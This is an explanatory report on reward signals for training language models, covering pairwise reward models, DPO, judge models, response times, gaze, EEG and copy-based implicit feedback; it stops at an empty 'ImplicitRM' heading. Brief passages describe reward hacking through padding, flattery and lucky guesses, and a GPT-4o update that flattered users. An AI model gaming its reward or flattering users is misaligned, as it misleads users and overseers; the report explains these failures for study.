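# Reward Signals for Language Models Beyond Pairwise Text Preferences: Multimodal, Implicit and Long-Horizon

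## Reward models and what a comparison of two texts leaves out

In language model training, a reward signal is a number that measures how good an output was. Developers first train a model to predict the next word across an enormous body of text (pretraining), which makes it a fluent text generator but not yet an assistant. In much of the next phase, post-training, they sample outputs from the model, give each a reward, and adjust the model to make high-reward outputs more likely.

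Since the early 2020s, the number used as a reward in training a language model has usually come from a *reward model*, a second network that developers fit to people's choices between two texts and then use in place of those people. A choice between two texts carries little information, so researchers have also tried to learn from signals such as how long a rater hesitated, what a user copied or corrected, how a picture looks or a voice sounds, and whether a task succeeded many turns or hours later. Most of these proposals reuse methods first developed for comparing texts, so the report covers those methods first.

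### From comparisons to scores

Modern recipes still build on the one OpenAI used for InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, which its developers describe in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). A team of about 40 contractors wrote example answers to prompts, and OpenAI fine-tuned its model GPT-3 to imitate them. Then came the comparisons. The contractors ranked between four and nine responses per prompt, for some 33,000 prompts. Any such ranking breaks down into *pairwise comparisons*, labels that mark which of two responses to the same prompt is better. (Nine responses give 36 of them.)

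The reward model itself starts life as a language model. Developers take off the last layer, which outputs word probabilities, and put on a small one that outputs a single number for a prompt and response together. To fit that number to the comparisons they use the *Bradley-Terry model*, a formula from 1952 that turns the difference between two scores into the probability that a judge prefers one item to the other. Lambert, in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on these methods, writes it as

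$$P(A \text{ preferred to } B) = \sigma(r_A - r_B) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r_A - r_B)}}$$

where $r_A$ and $r_B$ are the two scores. The loss for one comparison, the quantity that training pushes down, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability that the formula gives to the choice the labeler actually made.

Suppose the reward model gives response A a score of 2.0 and response B a score of 0.5. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that a labeler picks A is 0.82. If the labeler picked A, the loss is 0.20. If the labeler picked B, which had a predicted probability of only 0.18, the loss is 1.70 and training changes the scores much more.

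Only the difference between the two scores enters the formula. Scores of 12.0 and 10.5 would give the same probability of 0.82 and the same loss of 0.20, and developers could add a different constant to the scores for each prompt without changing any prediction. Scores therefore can't be compared across prompts. A poem that scores 3 isn't necessarily better by the standards of poems than a tax answer that scores 1 is by the standards of tax answers. OpenAI's developers shifted their scores so that the contractors' own example answers averaged zero, but a single overall shift leaves the offsets between prompts arbitrary. This doesn't matter for ranking responses to one prompt, but it matters a lot when someone wants to know whether a reply was any good, or to add the score to another kind of reward.

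The labels are also noisy. InstructGPT's labelers agreed with one another about 73% of the time. Reward models trained on some of the labelers' comparisons predicted those labelers' choices with 72% accuracy and other labelers' choices with just under 70%.

### From scores to a trained policy

The last step needs prompts but no labels. The language model being trained, which researchers call the *policy* because it is a rule for choosing outputs, writes a response to a prompt. The reward model scores the response, and a reinforcement learning algorithm makes high-scoring responses more likely. OpenAI used 31,000 prompts for this step. The whole procedure is called reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF.

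There is an obvious danger in it. The reward model learned from a limited sample of texts, and as the policy changes it produces texts less and less like that sample. Pan, Liang and Lin (2026), in *Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning*, describe this as a forced move from interpolation to extrapolation. The standard precaution is a penalty on the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution has moved from another:

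$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\right)$$

Here $x$ is the prompt, $y$ the response, $\pi$ the policy and $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ the model it started from. The objective subtracts from each response's reward $\beta$ times the natural logarithm of how much likelier the response has become. With $\beta$ at 0.1, a response that is now a hundred times likelier than at the start loses 0.46 from its reward. A larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, which leaves it less room to increase the reward.

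Labelers preferred the largest InstructGPT model's outputs to plain GPT-3's about 85% of the time, and 71% of the time when GPT-3 had a few worked examples in its prompt.

A reward model is also useful without further training. In *best-of-N*, a developer samples N responses and keeps the one the reward model scores highest. Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) warn in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?* that naively raising N can make the chosen responses worse, because a larger sample also contains more responses that the reward model scores too highly.

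It is also possible to skip the separate reward model. *Direct Preference Optimization* (2023) introduced the method of that name, DPO, which trains the policy straight from comparisons. The trick is algebraic, and *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) lays it out. For any reward $r$, the policy that maximizes the KL-penalized objective has a known form:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

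$Z(x)$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to one. Turn the equation around, and the reward comes out as

$$r(x,y) = \beta \log\frac{\pi^*(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

Nobody can compute $Z(x)$ in practice, because it is a sum over every possible response. But it depends only on the prompt, which makes it exactly the kind of constant that the Bradley-Terry formula ignores. Put this expression in for both scores, and $Z(x)$ cancels. What remains is a loss on the policy's own probabilities:

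$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta \log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta \log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

with $y_c$ the chosen response and $y_r$ the rejected one. In words, training makes the chosen response likelier, relative to the starting model, than the rejected one.

The term "implicit reward" has two unrelated meanings. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) uses it for the quantity $\beta \log(\pi/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$, the reward that a DPO-trained model's probabilities define. Others use it for a reward that developers infer from behavior, such as a user copying an answer or rephrasing a question. A DPO model can have an implicit reward in the first sense even if every label used to train it came from a paid rater who chose the better of two texts.

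### Judges, checks and reward hacking

The reinforcement learning step doesn't require the reward to come from a Bradley-Terry scorer. Pan and colleagues point out that the main families of methods differ mostly in what the reward represents and much less in the algorithm.

One alternative is a *judge model* (or generative reward model), a language model prompted or trained to evaluate outputs in words before giving a verdict. Developers often give it a rubric, a written list of criteria. Another is a *verifiable reward*, a score from an automatic check, such as whether code passes its tests or a final answer matches the correct one. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to this kind of training, recommends such checks wherever a task allows them, because they take little compute and return the same score every time. Helpfulness on open-ended tasks mostly can't be checked this way.

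All of these are stand-ins for what developers want, and training will exploit them wherever they differ from it. *Reward hacking* means raising the measured reward without improving what it was supposed to measure. In *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2026) give padding and flattery as typical results in models trained on human preferences, since raters tended to reward both. They say verifiable rewards can be hacked too. A check on the final answer gives full marks to a lucky guess, even if the reasoning before it is made up.

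### What the comparison drops

A pairwise label records that A beat B, but not *preference strength*, which is how much better A was. Developers often collect this information and then discard it. Lambert describes interfaces on which raters mark their preference on a five- or eight-point scale, from A being "much better" to B being "much better", after which developers keep only the winner in the training data.

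The gap between two fitted scores measures how predictably raters choose one text over the other, not how strongly they prefer it. If two essays are identical except for one typo, nearly every rater picks the clean one, so the gap should be large, though hardly anyone cares much about the difference. Two answers to a divisive political question might split raters evenly, and the gap would then be close to zero even if every rater felt strongly.

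Meta tried using the strength of raters' preferences for its Llama 2 models. It subtracted a margin from the score difference inside the loss, and the margin was larger when the rater's preference was stronger. In the earlier example, with scores of 2.0 and 0.5, a margin of 3 would raise the loss from 0.20 to 1.70, and training would keep widening the gap between the scores. Meta dropped the margin for Llama 3 because, Lambert reports, the improvements had shrunk with scale.

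There is better evidence that losing the strength of a preference is tolerable, at least for some purposes. *Large Language Model Alignment with Complex Feedback* (2026), a survey of feedback types, analyzes HelpSteer3, a public dataset of choices, scores and written comments from human annotators. The choices alone held most of the information needed to recover the overall preference, and scores and comments added only a little. This counts against collecting elaborate feedback by default, though the test somewhat favored bare choices because its target was the overall preference itself. The researchers similarly caution that a binary label may be enough to find the general direction but not to find the step where a chain of reasoning went wrong.

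A comparison of two texts omits how strongly the judge prefers one, and it also omits anything outside the text. A text-only reward model cannot tell whether a description fits the photograph it describes, or whether the voice behind a transcript was warm or sneering. Developers can collect comparisons of images or recordings in much the same way, but the reward model must then take images or audio as input, and a label applies to the whole picture even if the fault is in one corner.

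A comparison also depends on who makes it. OpenAI's contractors had not written the prompts themselves, and the InstructGPT developers acknowledged that a labeler might misjudge what a prompt's writer had wanted. Someone with a broken script knows whether a suggested fix worked, but a rater usually knows only whether it looked plausible. Companies can ask users directly, with thumbs-up buttons or by showing two answers side by side. Lambert notes that some companies train on the results while others use them only to evaluate models. Image generators such as Midjourney show several pictures for each request, and their developers train on which one the user selects. But users do most things without being asked for a judgment. They copy an answer, edit it, or ask the same thing again in different words, and evidence of this kind is called *implicit feedback*.

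Last, the comparison does not cover what happens after the response. In standard RLHF, an episode consists of one prompt, one response and one score. Lambert stresses that the response has no influence on the next prompt, which is drawn from a dataset. A debugging suggestion that reads well but wastes the user's next hour can therefore earn full reward. Asking raters to predict the consequences does little to fix this. Early in the InstructGPT project, labelers marked whether an output was "potentially harmful", but the developers dropped this question because it required too much speculation about how people would eventually use the text. They switched to narrower questions that a labeler could answer from the text alone, such as whether the output contained violent content.

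### Where the richer signals come from, and what training already mixes

The idea of learning a reward from interaction with users is older than text comparisons. *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger and colleagues, 2018) set out a research program at DeepMind based on the premise that users have only an implicit grasp of what they want, and so cannot write it down as a reward function. It proposed learning the reward from interaction with the user and then optimizing it with reinforcement learning. Comparing two texts is one form of interaction that takes very little effort. The builders of recommender systems, the programs that choose what a shop or video site shows next, had already spent years learning from clicks and viewing time, without raters, and had often seen how badly a click can misrepresent what a person values.

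As for current practice, the August 2026 survey of feedback types finds that most large pipelines still rely mainly on binary preference labels. The published recipes of several leading open-weight models look more mixed than that. DeepSeek's R1, from 2025, went through large-scale training on verifiable rewards for reasoning, and then a final stage that combined such rewards with preference-based reward models. The developers of *GLM-5* (2026) blend three kinds of reward, and they are candid about the faults of each. Fixed rules are precise but cover only what a rule can express. Learned scorers give steady signals but are easier to hack. Judge models resist hacking better, and their verdicts vary more. (The training algorithms in these recipes often score a response relative to others for the same prompt, so an arbitrary per-prompt constant does no harm there either.)

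*Step 3.5 Flash* (2026) divides its reward signals by task. Rule-based checkers handle logic and code, one judge compares open-ended responses with a fixed reference, and another grades research reports against a rubric, marking each criterion as satisfied, partly satisfied or unsatisfied. For science and mathematics questions, the developers replaced a plain answer-matching program with a model that checks answers, and gained 2.0% on average.

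*DeepSeek-V4* (2026) goes furthest, abandoning conventional scalar reward models altogether. For tasks that are hard to verify, the policy itself serves as a judge with rubrics, and it is trained to evaluate and generate at the same time. Its developers report robust scoring from only a small set of human annotations. Wang and colleagues worry that in this sort of arrangement the evaluator and policy adapt to each other and can end up with the same blind spots. It is hard to know from outside whether the scoring stays robust under longer training, since companies often document these practices only in part, as *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) observes.

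These recipes mostly add programs and other models to the pairwise label. The best-known attempt to add signals from users went badly. OpenAI has said that it mixed users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings into the reward for a GPT-4o update in April 2025. Lambert, in *Lecture 9*, describes that update as validating nearly anything a user said, and OpenAI withdrew it within days.

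## Ratings, response times, gaze and brain signals from raters

Developers have far more control over paid raters than over the users of a live product. They can ask a rater for several kinds of judgment, time each one and, in a laboratory, record eye movements or brain activity. To train on these signals, they need a rule for turning them into evidence about the reward.

### One hidden reward behind many kinds of feedback

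Jeon, Milli and Dragan proposed a general rule in 2020 and called it *reward-rational choice*. Whatever a person does counts as a choice from a set of options, and the rule assumes that people choose better options more often, though not every time. If option $c$ has reward $r(c)$, then

$$P(c \mid r) = \frac{e^{k\,r(c)}}{\sum_{c'} e^{k\,r(c')}}$$

The sum runs over all the options, and $k$ sets how reliably the person picks the best one. At $k = 0$ the choice is random, and at very large $k$ the person nearly always picks the best option. With two texts as the options and $k = 1$, this is the Bradley-Terry formula. The formula also applies when no one presents the options explicitly. For example, a person who demonstrates how to pour tea chooses from all the movements they could have made, and a person who presses a robot's emergency stop chooses to stop the robot rather than let it continue.

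Each act therefore has a *likelihood*, the probability that the person would have done it if the reward were such-and-such. If the acts are independent given the reward, their likelihoods multiply, so very different acts can update one estimate. Baur, Metz and colleagues (2026), in *MAVRL*, write this as Bayes' rule with one factor per type of feedback:

$$p(r \mid D) \propto p(r) \prod_m p(D_m \mid r)$$

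Here $p(r)$ is the developer's belief before any feedback, and $D_m$ is all the feedback of type $m$.

A developer can combine star ratings with comparisons without converting one into the other. Suppose the developer thinks a rater is equally likely to want short answers or detailed ones. The rater picks the shorter of two answers, which someone who likes short answers would do 70% of the time and someone who likes detail 30% of the time. The odds are now 7 to 3 that the rater wants short answers. The rater then gives a detailed answer two stars out of five, which someone who likes short answers would do 50% of the time and someone who likes detail 20% of the time. The odds rise to 35 to 6, or a probability of about 85% that the rater wants short answers.

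The hard part is choosing the likelihoods. For ratings, Baur and colleagues assume that a rater has a noisy impression of the reward and a set of cutpoints that divide it into grades. On a three-point scale with cutpoints at 0 and 2, their formula gives a response with reward 1 the middle grade 46% of the time and each of the others 27% of the time. A response with reward 3 gets the top grade 73% of the time. If a rater keeps the same cutpoints from prompt to prompt, ratings also make scores comparable across prompts, which comparisons alone can't do. That condition is doubtful, since people may well apply different standards to different kinds of request. For an emergency stop, the probability rises with the mistakes the machine has made so far, and the model can give recent mistakes more weight.

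In *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types*, Metz, Geiszl and colleagues (2025) simulated six kinds of feedback: ratings from 1 to 10, comparisons, demonstrations, corrections of a poor attempt, scores for whole groups of similar situations ("descriptions"), and comparisons between such groups. They trained a reward model on each kind, and then an agent on each reward model, in ten control environments: six with simulated bodies learning to move, one with a robot arm and three with highway driving. Ordinary comparisons had no special advantage. Descriptions and comparisons of descriptions generally produced the best agents, though demonstrations worked best in one swimming task.

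When Metz and colleagues averaged the six reward models, the resulting agent performed as well as the agent trained on the best single feedback type in one environment, but no better than the average single-type agent in another. They also found that a reward model's correlation with the true reward poorly predicted how well the agent trained on it would perform.

Baur and colleagues object to this kind of averaging because separately trained reward models can differ in scale and certainty. They instead fit one reward to all the feedback at once. In their control benchmarks, this beat learning from any single type of feedback, and the resulting policies performed better when the environment changed.

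These results don't show that mixed feedback would improve a language model, a question Metz and colleagues leave to future work. Their simulated people had access to the true reward or to expert policies, and text has no true reward function. The best-performing feedback also seems the hardest to collect from people. In the simulation, it gives the average reward of a whole cluster of situations, so a human rater would have to accurately score a category such as "answers that open with an apology". The experiments also used a similar number of examples of each feedback type, although writing a good answer takes a rater much longer than clicking on the better of two.

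### What a response time adds

A rater's response time is easy to record. People tend to decide quickly when one option is clearly better and slowly when the two are close. Psychologists describe this with the *drift-diffusion model*, which treats a decision as a running total of evidence that starts at zero. The total drifts toward the better option at a speed $v$, the difference between the two rewards, while random noise pushes it up and down. The rater picks A if the total reaches an upper boundary first, and B if it reaches a lower boundary first. *In-Context Reward Adaptation for Robust Preference Modeling* (Sun, Xu and Wei, 2026) puts the boundaries at plus and minus one half, which keeps the formulas simple.

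Write $E$ for the running total and $p$ for the probability that the rater picks A. In a process like this the average of $e^{-2vE}$ never changes, so it still equals its starting value of 1 when the decision ends. At that point $E$ is $\tfrac12$ with probability $p$ and $-\tfrac12$ with probability $1-p$. So

$$p\,e^{-v} + (1-p)\,e^{v} = 1 \quad\Longrightarrow\quad p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-v}}$$

which is the Bradley-Terry probability again.

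The noise averages out to zero, so the average final total must equal the drift multiplied by the average decision time. The average final total is $\tfrac12 p - \tfrac12(1-p)$, which works out to $\tfrac12\tanh(v/2)$. (The function tanh is an S-shaped curve that runs from −1 to 1.) Dividing by $v$ gives the mean decision time:

$$\mathbb{E}[T] = \frac{\tanh(v/2)}{2v}$$

Now code the choice as $y = 1$ for A and $y = -1$ for B. Its mean is $2p - 1$, or $\tanh(v/2)$, and so

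$$\frac{\mathbb{E}[y]}{2\,\mathbb{E}[T]} = v$$

The mean choice divided by twice the mean time returns the reward difference itself. A few values, with time in the model's own units, show where the clock helps:

| Reward difference $v$ | Probability of picking A | Mean decision time |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 |
| 0.5 | 0.62 | 0.24 |
| 4 | 0.98 | 0.12 |
| 6 | 0.998 | 0.08 |

When $v$ rises from 4 to 6, the mean response time falls by almost a third, but the rater's choice changes in fewer than 2 comparisons out of 100. A developer who sees only choices therefore needs a great many comparisons to detect the increase. Choices are more informative than times for close calls. When $v$ rises from 0 to 0.5, the share of choices for A rises from 50% to 62%, while the mean time hardly changes.

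This model has only one $v$, though, so a developer with enough of the rater's choices could estimate it from the Bradley-Terry formula alone. Response times let the developer estimate the same gap from less data, but they don't measure how much the rater cares. A rater who spots the one typo that separates two essays, as in the earlier example, decides at once, even if the typo matters little to them.

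The identity also needs averages, and a rater normally sees a given pair once. One could train a second model to predict the mean time $t$ for each pair, and then fit $v$ by minimizing $(y - 2vt)^2$. But any error in $t$ would go straight into the reward. Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, avoid this with a loss that also uses the observed time $T$ and a rough first estimate $\rho$ of the reward difference, which can come from choices alone. With the boundaries at one half, it is

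$$\big(y - 2(T - t)\rho - 2vt\big)^2 = \big(y - 2T\rho + 2t(\rho - v)\big)^2$$

In the second form, $t$ appears only multiplied by $\rho - v$, so a moderate error in the predicted time has very little effect if the rough estimate is close to the truth. Statisticians call a loss with this property *Neyman-orthogonal*.

For rewards that are a weighted sum of features, Sawarni and colleagues prove that the error of the choice-only method grows exponentially with the size of the true rewards, while the error of their method grows only polynomially. This is because, as the table shows, choices stop being informative once nearly all of them go the same way. They also tested the loss on a dataset of about 500,000 generated images, where it recovered rewards more accurately than choices alone. But the choices came from a scoring model rather than people, and the researchers simulated the response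 times with the same drift-diffusion model that the loss assumes. The test is good evidence that the method works if people behave like the model, but it didn't check whether they do.

### Real clocks and real raters

A rater who compares two texts spends most of the time reading. At 240 words a minute, two 300-word answers take two and a half minutes to read, and the decision may take a few seconds. A pair of answers that is 10% longer adds 15 seconds, which could easily exceed any difference due to preference. Sawarni and colleagues treat the time before deliberation starts as a known constant. This is common in studies with pictures, but they note that in language tasks that time may depend on the text. It is also doubtful that reading and deciding are separate stages, since a rater can make up their mind halfway through the second answer.

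Response times also vary between raters because more cautious raters have wider boundaries in the model. With boundaries at plus and minus 1, the mean time for $v = 0.5$ is 0.92 instead of 0.24, nearly four times as long for the same preference. Distractions also affect response times. If a rater answers the phone during an easy comparison, the long response time looks like indecision.

*ResponseRank* (Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues, 2025) therefore uses only the order of response times within groups of similar comparisons, such as those by one rater. Within each group, it trains the reward model so that faster comparisons get larger score gaps between winner and loser. It also adds a dummy item with a fixed gap of 0 at the bottom of each ranking, so that every winner has to outscore its loser. The probability of a ranking comes from the Plackett-Luce model, which fills the ranking from the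 top, choosing each item from those left with probability proportional to $e^{\text{gap}}$.

Suppose the reward model gives two comparisons score gaps of 1.7 and 0.5. If the rater was faster on the first, the probability of the observed ranking is

$$\frac{e^{1.7}}{e^{1.7}+e^{0.5}+1}\times\frac{e^{0.5}}{e^{0.5}+1} \approx 0.42$$

for a loss of 0.87. If the rater was faster on the second, the probability is 0.17 and the loss 1.76, so training pushes the gaps toward the opposite order. A group with a single comparison gives the ordinary Bradley-Terry loss, which means developers can mix in data that has no timing at all.

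In simulations where each group had its own response speed, ResponseRank needed 61% to 83% as much data to match a Bradley-Terry model. Another method, which assumed a fixed formula linking response time to preference, did worse than ignoring response times because the formula didn't account for the speed differences.

Rankings based on response time performed poorly with real raters. Kaufmann and colleagues tested them on MultiPref, a dataset in which 227 crowdworkers compared language model responses, with four annotations for each comparison. The researchers suspect that the annotation form caused the poor results, because it also asked for the strength of the preference, judgments on separate criteria and a justification, all of which lengthened the recorded times.

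The same method did work when comparisons were ranked by how far the four annotators agreed. Accuracy on RewardBench 2, a public test of reward models, rose by 3.0 percentage points, and the agreement-based model matched the standard one with about 30% fewer pairs. Measuring agreement requires paying for several labels per pair, however. Ranking by the annotators' own statements that a preference was "slight" or "clear" raised accuracy by 0.6 points, which was not statistically significant. That fits Meta's experience with Llama, where the benefit of stated preference strength faded.

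There is some evidence from people that times can help, but it is about food. Sun and colleagues wanted a reward model that adapts to a new person *in context*: it reads a handful of that person's earlier choices as part of its input and predicts the next one, without retraining. They prove that a simplified transformer with one linear attention layer can't always do this from choices alone, however many it sees. It can only apply a fixed linear map to a summary of the choices, and the relation between that summary and the reward is curved. The ratio of choice to time straightens the relation out. The theorem doesn't cover full-sized transformers, but in a simulation with GPT-2, an early OpenAI model, accuracy on unfamiliar kinds of people went from 69% to 88% once the model also saw response times. (On familiar kinds of people it slipped from 93% to 91%.)

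They then used a psychology dataset in which 42 participants chose between pairs of food items. With 16 earlier choices as input, adding response times raised accuracy for participants held out of training from 63% to 71%. With only four earlier choices, the gain was about two points. This result is compatible with the failure on MultiPref, because choosing a snack involves far less reading than comparing two essays. Together, the two results suggest that response times are worth trying for images or very short texts, with an interface that records the choice before asking anything else.

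### Where raters look

An eye tracker records how long the eyes rest on each word, which separates some of what a single response time combines. Researchers use these recordings to compute measures such as the length of the first pause on a word, the number of pauses, and the total time spent on it. However, the equipment is expensive, and a reward model has to score millions of outputs that nobody is looking at. *Integrating Cognitive Processing Signals into Language Models* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and Arapakis, 2025), a review of the field, identifies privacy as another obstacle. A common way around all three obstacles is to train a small model on existing recordings to predict gaze for any new text.

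*Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024) introduced GazeReward, which adds predicted gaze data to a reward model's input. A frozen gaze predictor takes the prompt and response and outputs between one and five gaze measures for each *token* (a word or piece of a word). A small network converts these measures into vectors the same size as the reward model's token vectors. GazeReward either adds them to the token vectors or places them in front as a separate block. Training on comparisons then proceeds as usual.

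The researchers tried this on two public preference datasets, OASST1 and HelpSteer2, with about 6,000 training pairs each. These are the percentages of test pairs ranked correctly, without gaze and with the best gaze variant for each model:

| Base model | OASST1, text only | OASST1, with gaze | HelpSteer2, text only | HelpSteer2, with gaze |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3 8B Instruct | 65.9 | 70.2 | 54.7 | 62.3 |
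| Llama 3 8B | 65.5 | 71.5 | 53.3 | 62.4 |
| Mistral 7B | 66.3 | 71.0 | 54.1 | 58.7 |

The claimed gains above 10% are relative, and the largest absolute gain here is about 9 points. The gains are also somewhat inflated because they come from the best of three to six variants on test sets of only about 400 pairs. On the first version of RewardBench, Mistral went from 41% to over 60%, but its baseline was broken, since random guessing would score about 50%.

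The gaze predictor computes its output from the same text that the reward model already has, so predicted gaze contains no information about how any actual rater reacted. It can add general knowledge about which words slow readers down, learned from other people reading other texts. This might well help a small reward model with little training data, but it is much less clear whether it would help a large one. The researchers had not yet trained a policy on the improved rewards.

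Recorded gaze could in principle provide more information. For the *OASST-ETC Dataset* (Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues, 2025), an eye tracker recorded 24 people as they each judged pairs of answers to 30 prompts. On the rejected answers, they spent more time per word, paused longer when they first reached a word, and paused more often. The differences were reliable but small, around a fifth of a standard deviation. If they follow a bell curve, the rejected answer had the longer reading time per word in about 58% of pairs. Word length doesn't explain the extra reading time, since the preferred answers had longer words on average, and people look at longer words for longer.

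The "rejected" labels in this analysis came from the original dataset and were made by other people, so the result shows how gaze relates to their judgments. Gaze might track the reader's own choice more closely. When the researchers replaced the recordings with predicted gaze, the gap in total reading time shrank by 40%. On the answers that all three readers in a group had annotated, all of the recorded differences were statistically significant, but none of the predicted ones were. Predicted gaze therefore loses some of the signal from real readers, and keeping it requires recording people in a laboratory.

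### Brain signals

Electroencephalography (EEG) measures electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. The brain produces a recognizable response, the *error-related potential*, when a person sees something go wrong, and roboticists have used it as a reward. Kim, Shin and Jang (2025), in *Accelerating Reinforcement Learning via Error-Related Human Brain Signals*, trained a simulated robot arm to move an object past obstacles. The arm's ordinary reward registered only success and collisions. To this they added a term based on $p$, a decoder's estimate of the probability that an observer perceived the last action as a mistake:

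$$r_{\text{total}} = r_{\text{task}} + \alpha\,(0.5 - p)$$

With $\alpha$ at 0.3, an action's reward falls by 0.09 if the decoder assigns an 80% probability that the action looks wrong. The extra term gives the arm feedback at every step, including the many steps where the task reward provides none.

The arm succeeded 22% of the time without brain signals and 37% of the time with $\alpha$ at 0.3. At 0.5 its success rate dropped to 14%, apparently because noise in the signal made it overcautious. The spread across runs was as large as the averages, so the exact percentages are not very reliable. The decoders worked across people, which is more encouraging. For each of the 12 participants, Kim and colleagues trained a decoder on data from the other 11, and the arm learned faster with signals from nearly all 12 participants. However, the recordings came from an earlier experiment in which the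 participants watched a robot, and none of them saw the arm being trained.

Unlike a robot's movement, a conversation usually has no obvious moment at which it goes wrong. This was the main difficulty for Mihić Zidar, Klug and colleagues (2026) in *Decoding Workload and Agreement From EEG During Spoken Dialogue With Conversational AI*. In their pilot study, two participants wore 64 gel electrodes and watched a cursor jump around a grid, toward or away from a target. The researchers used these recordings to train a separate decoder of "agreement" for each person, which told good jumps from bad ones with 67% and 64% accuracy (anything above 56% beat chance). The participants then talked with an AI agent that completed sentences with either expected words, such as onions going into "the soup", or jarring ones, such as someone tasting "the mold" in it.

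The decoder's output varied continuously throughout the conversation instead of responding to particular words. It did the same on the cursor recordings used to train it when the researchers ran it continuously rather than only at the cursor jumps. They decided not to test statistically whether it tracked agreement in the dialogue. A second decoder, for mental effort, did better with two other participants in a spoken spelling contest. Its estimate rose as the words got harder, though the trend was statistically significant for only one participant.

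Even with better decoding, the signal that the cursor task elicits would be a problematic reward. It grows with how much an event differs from what the person expected, and in a conversation the unexpected answer is sometimes right. An assistant that corrects a user's mistaken belief would presumably set off the same response as one that makes a mistake. A policy trained to avoid that response, which people can't easily withhold, would learn to tell them what they already think.

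## Clicks and copies as evidence of preference

Paid raters judge whatever a developer shows them, but most users read an answer and leave without rating it. Some copy the answer first, and a company with a popular assistant can log these copies at almost no cost. A copy is fairly good evidence that the user liked the answer. The absence of a copy is much harder to interpret.

A copy appears in the logs only if the user liked the answer and also acted on it. Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, write this as a product:

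$$Y = Y^* \cdot T$$

$Y$ is 1 if the user copied the answer, $Y^*$ is 1 if the user liked it, and $T$ is 1 if the user was disposed to act at all. The probability that $T$ is 1 is the *propensity*. The developer sees only $Y$, and a zero could come from an unhappy user or from a happy one with no use for the copy button. The logs therefore contain positive labels but no reliable negative ones. (Deliberate reactions, such as the hearts Meta has used to train a reward model, have the same gap, since a satisfied user may never press one.)

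The propensity also varies. People paste facts into documents, but they rarely paste small talk anywhere. Statisticians call the resulting distortion *selection bias*.

### A worked example

Suppose an assistant gives 100 factual answers and 100 chat answers, and users like 70 of each.

| | Factual | Chat |
|---|---|---|
| Liked answers | 70 | 70 |
| Chance that a user copies a liked answer | 0.6 | 0.05 |
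| Copied answers (expected) | 42 | 3.5 |
| Liked but not copied | 28 | 66.5 |
| Chance that an uncopied answer was liked | 0.48 | 0.69 |

A developer who counts every uncopied answer as disliked would estimate approval at 42% for factual answers and 3.5% for chat, although users liked 70% of each. Users actually liked most of the chat answers that this method counts as disliked.

Copy rates would rank responses to the same prompt correctly if the propensity to copy a liked response depended only on the prompt, but it surely depends on the response too. Suppose users with a programming question like an explanation 80% of the time and copy 10% of the explanations they like, while they like a script 50% of the time and copy 60% of the scripts they like. The copy rates are then 8% for explanations and 30% for scripts, so a policy trained on copies would learn to write scripts instead of explanations,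 even though users like explanations more often.

### Two remedies from recommender systems

Recommender systems have the same problem with clicks, and their builders have two standard remedies. The first is *inverse propensity weighting*, which gives a click more weight the less likely it was. Saito, Yaginuma and colleagues (2019), in *Unbiased Recommender Learning from Missing-Not-At-Random Implicit Feedback*, adapted it to data without negative labels. If $\theta$ is the propensity, and $\ell_1$ and $\ell_0$ are the losses for an item if the user likes it and if the user doesn't, their loss for one item is

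$$\frac{Y}{\theta}\,\ell_1 + \left(1 - \frac{Y}{\theta}\right)\ell_0$$

With $\theta$ at 0.05, a copied chat answer counts as 20 liked answers and minus 19 disliked ones. This gives the correct totals, since the 3.5 copies count as 70 liked answers and the number of disliked answers is 96.5 − 3.5 × 19, or 30. For factual answers, each copy counts as 1.67 liked answers, and the totals are again 70 and 30.

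A single extra weight for all copies can't bring approval to 70% for both factual and chat answers, because a copied factual answer would need a weight of about 3.2 and a copied chat answer about 64.

The estimate is noisy when propensities are small, even if they are correct. In the example, its variance under Saito and colleagues' formula is 20 times larger for chat answers than for factual ones. If users copied two chat answers, the estimated approval would be 40%, and if they copied six, it would be 120%. The usual fix is *clipping*, which replaces any propensity below a floor with the floor. This reduces the noise but reintroduces bias. For example, a floor of 0.2 would put estimated approval of chat answers at 17.5%.

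The larger obstacle is obtaining $\theta$. In a recommender system, $\theta$ is the probability that the user saw the item, and the site may have records of what users saw. *Automatic Debiased Learning from Positive, Unlabeled, and Exposure Data* (2023) uses such records to recover preferences, assuming that exposure is independent of preference given the known features. An assistant's user has nearly always seen the answer, so the developer would instead need to know whether the user was disposed to copy it, which logs don't record.

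The second remedy, *positive-unlabeled learning*, treats the unlabeled items as a mixture of liked and disliked ones. Its most common form assumes that every positive item has the same chance $c$ of getting a label. Bekker and Davis (2018) explain in *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data under the Selected At Random Assumption* that, in this case, an item's probability of being positive equals its probability of being labeled divided by $c$. A developer can estimate $c$ by checking what share of a small random sample is positive.

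In the example, users copied 45.5 of the 140 answers they liked, so $c$ is 0.325. Dividing the copy rates by $c$ gives an approval of 129% for factual answers and 11% for chat. This method allows for the missing negatives but fails when propensities differ. Inverse propensity weighting can correct for different propensities, but only if they are known in advance.

### ImplicitRM

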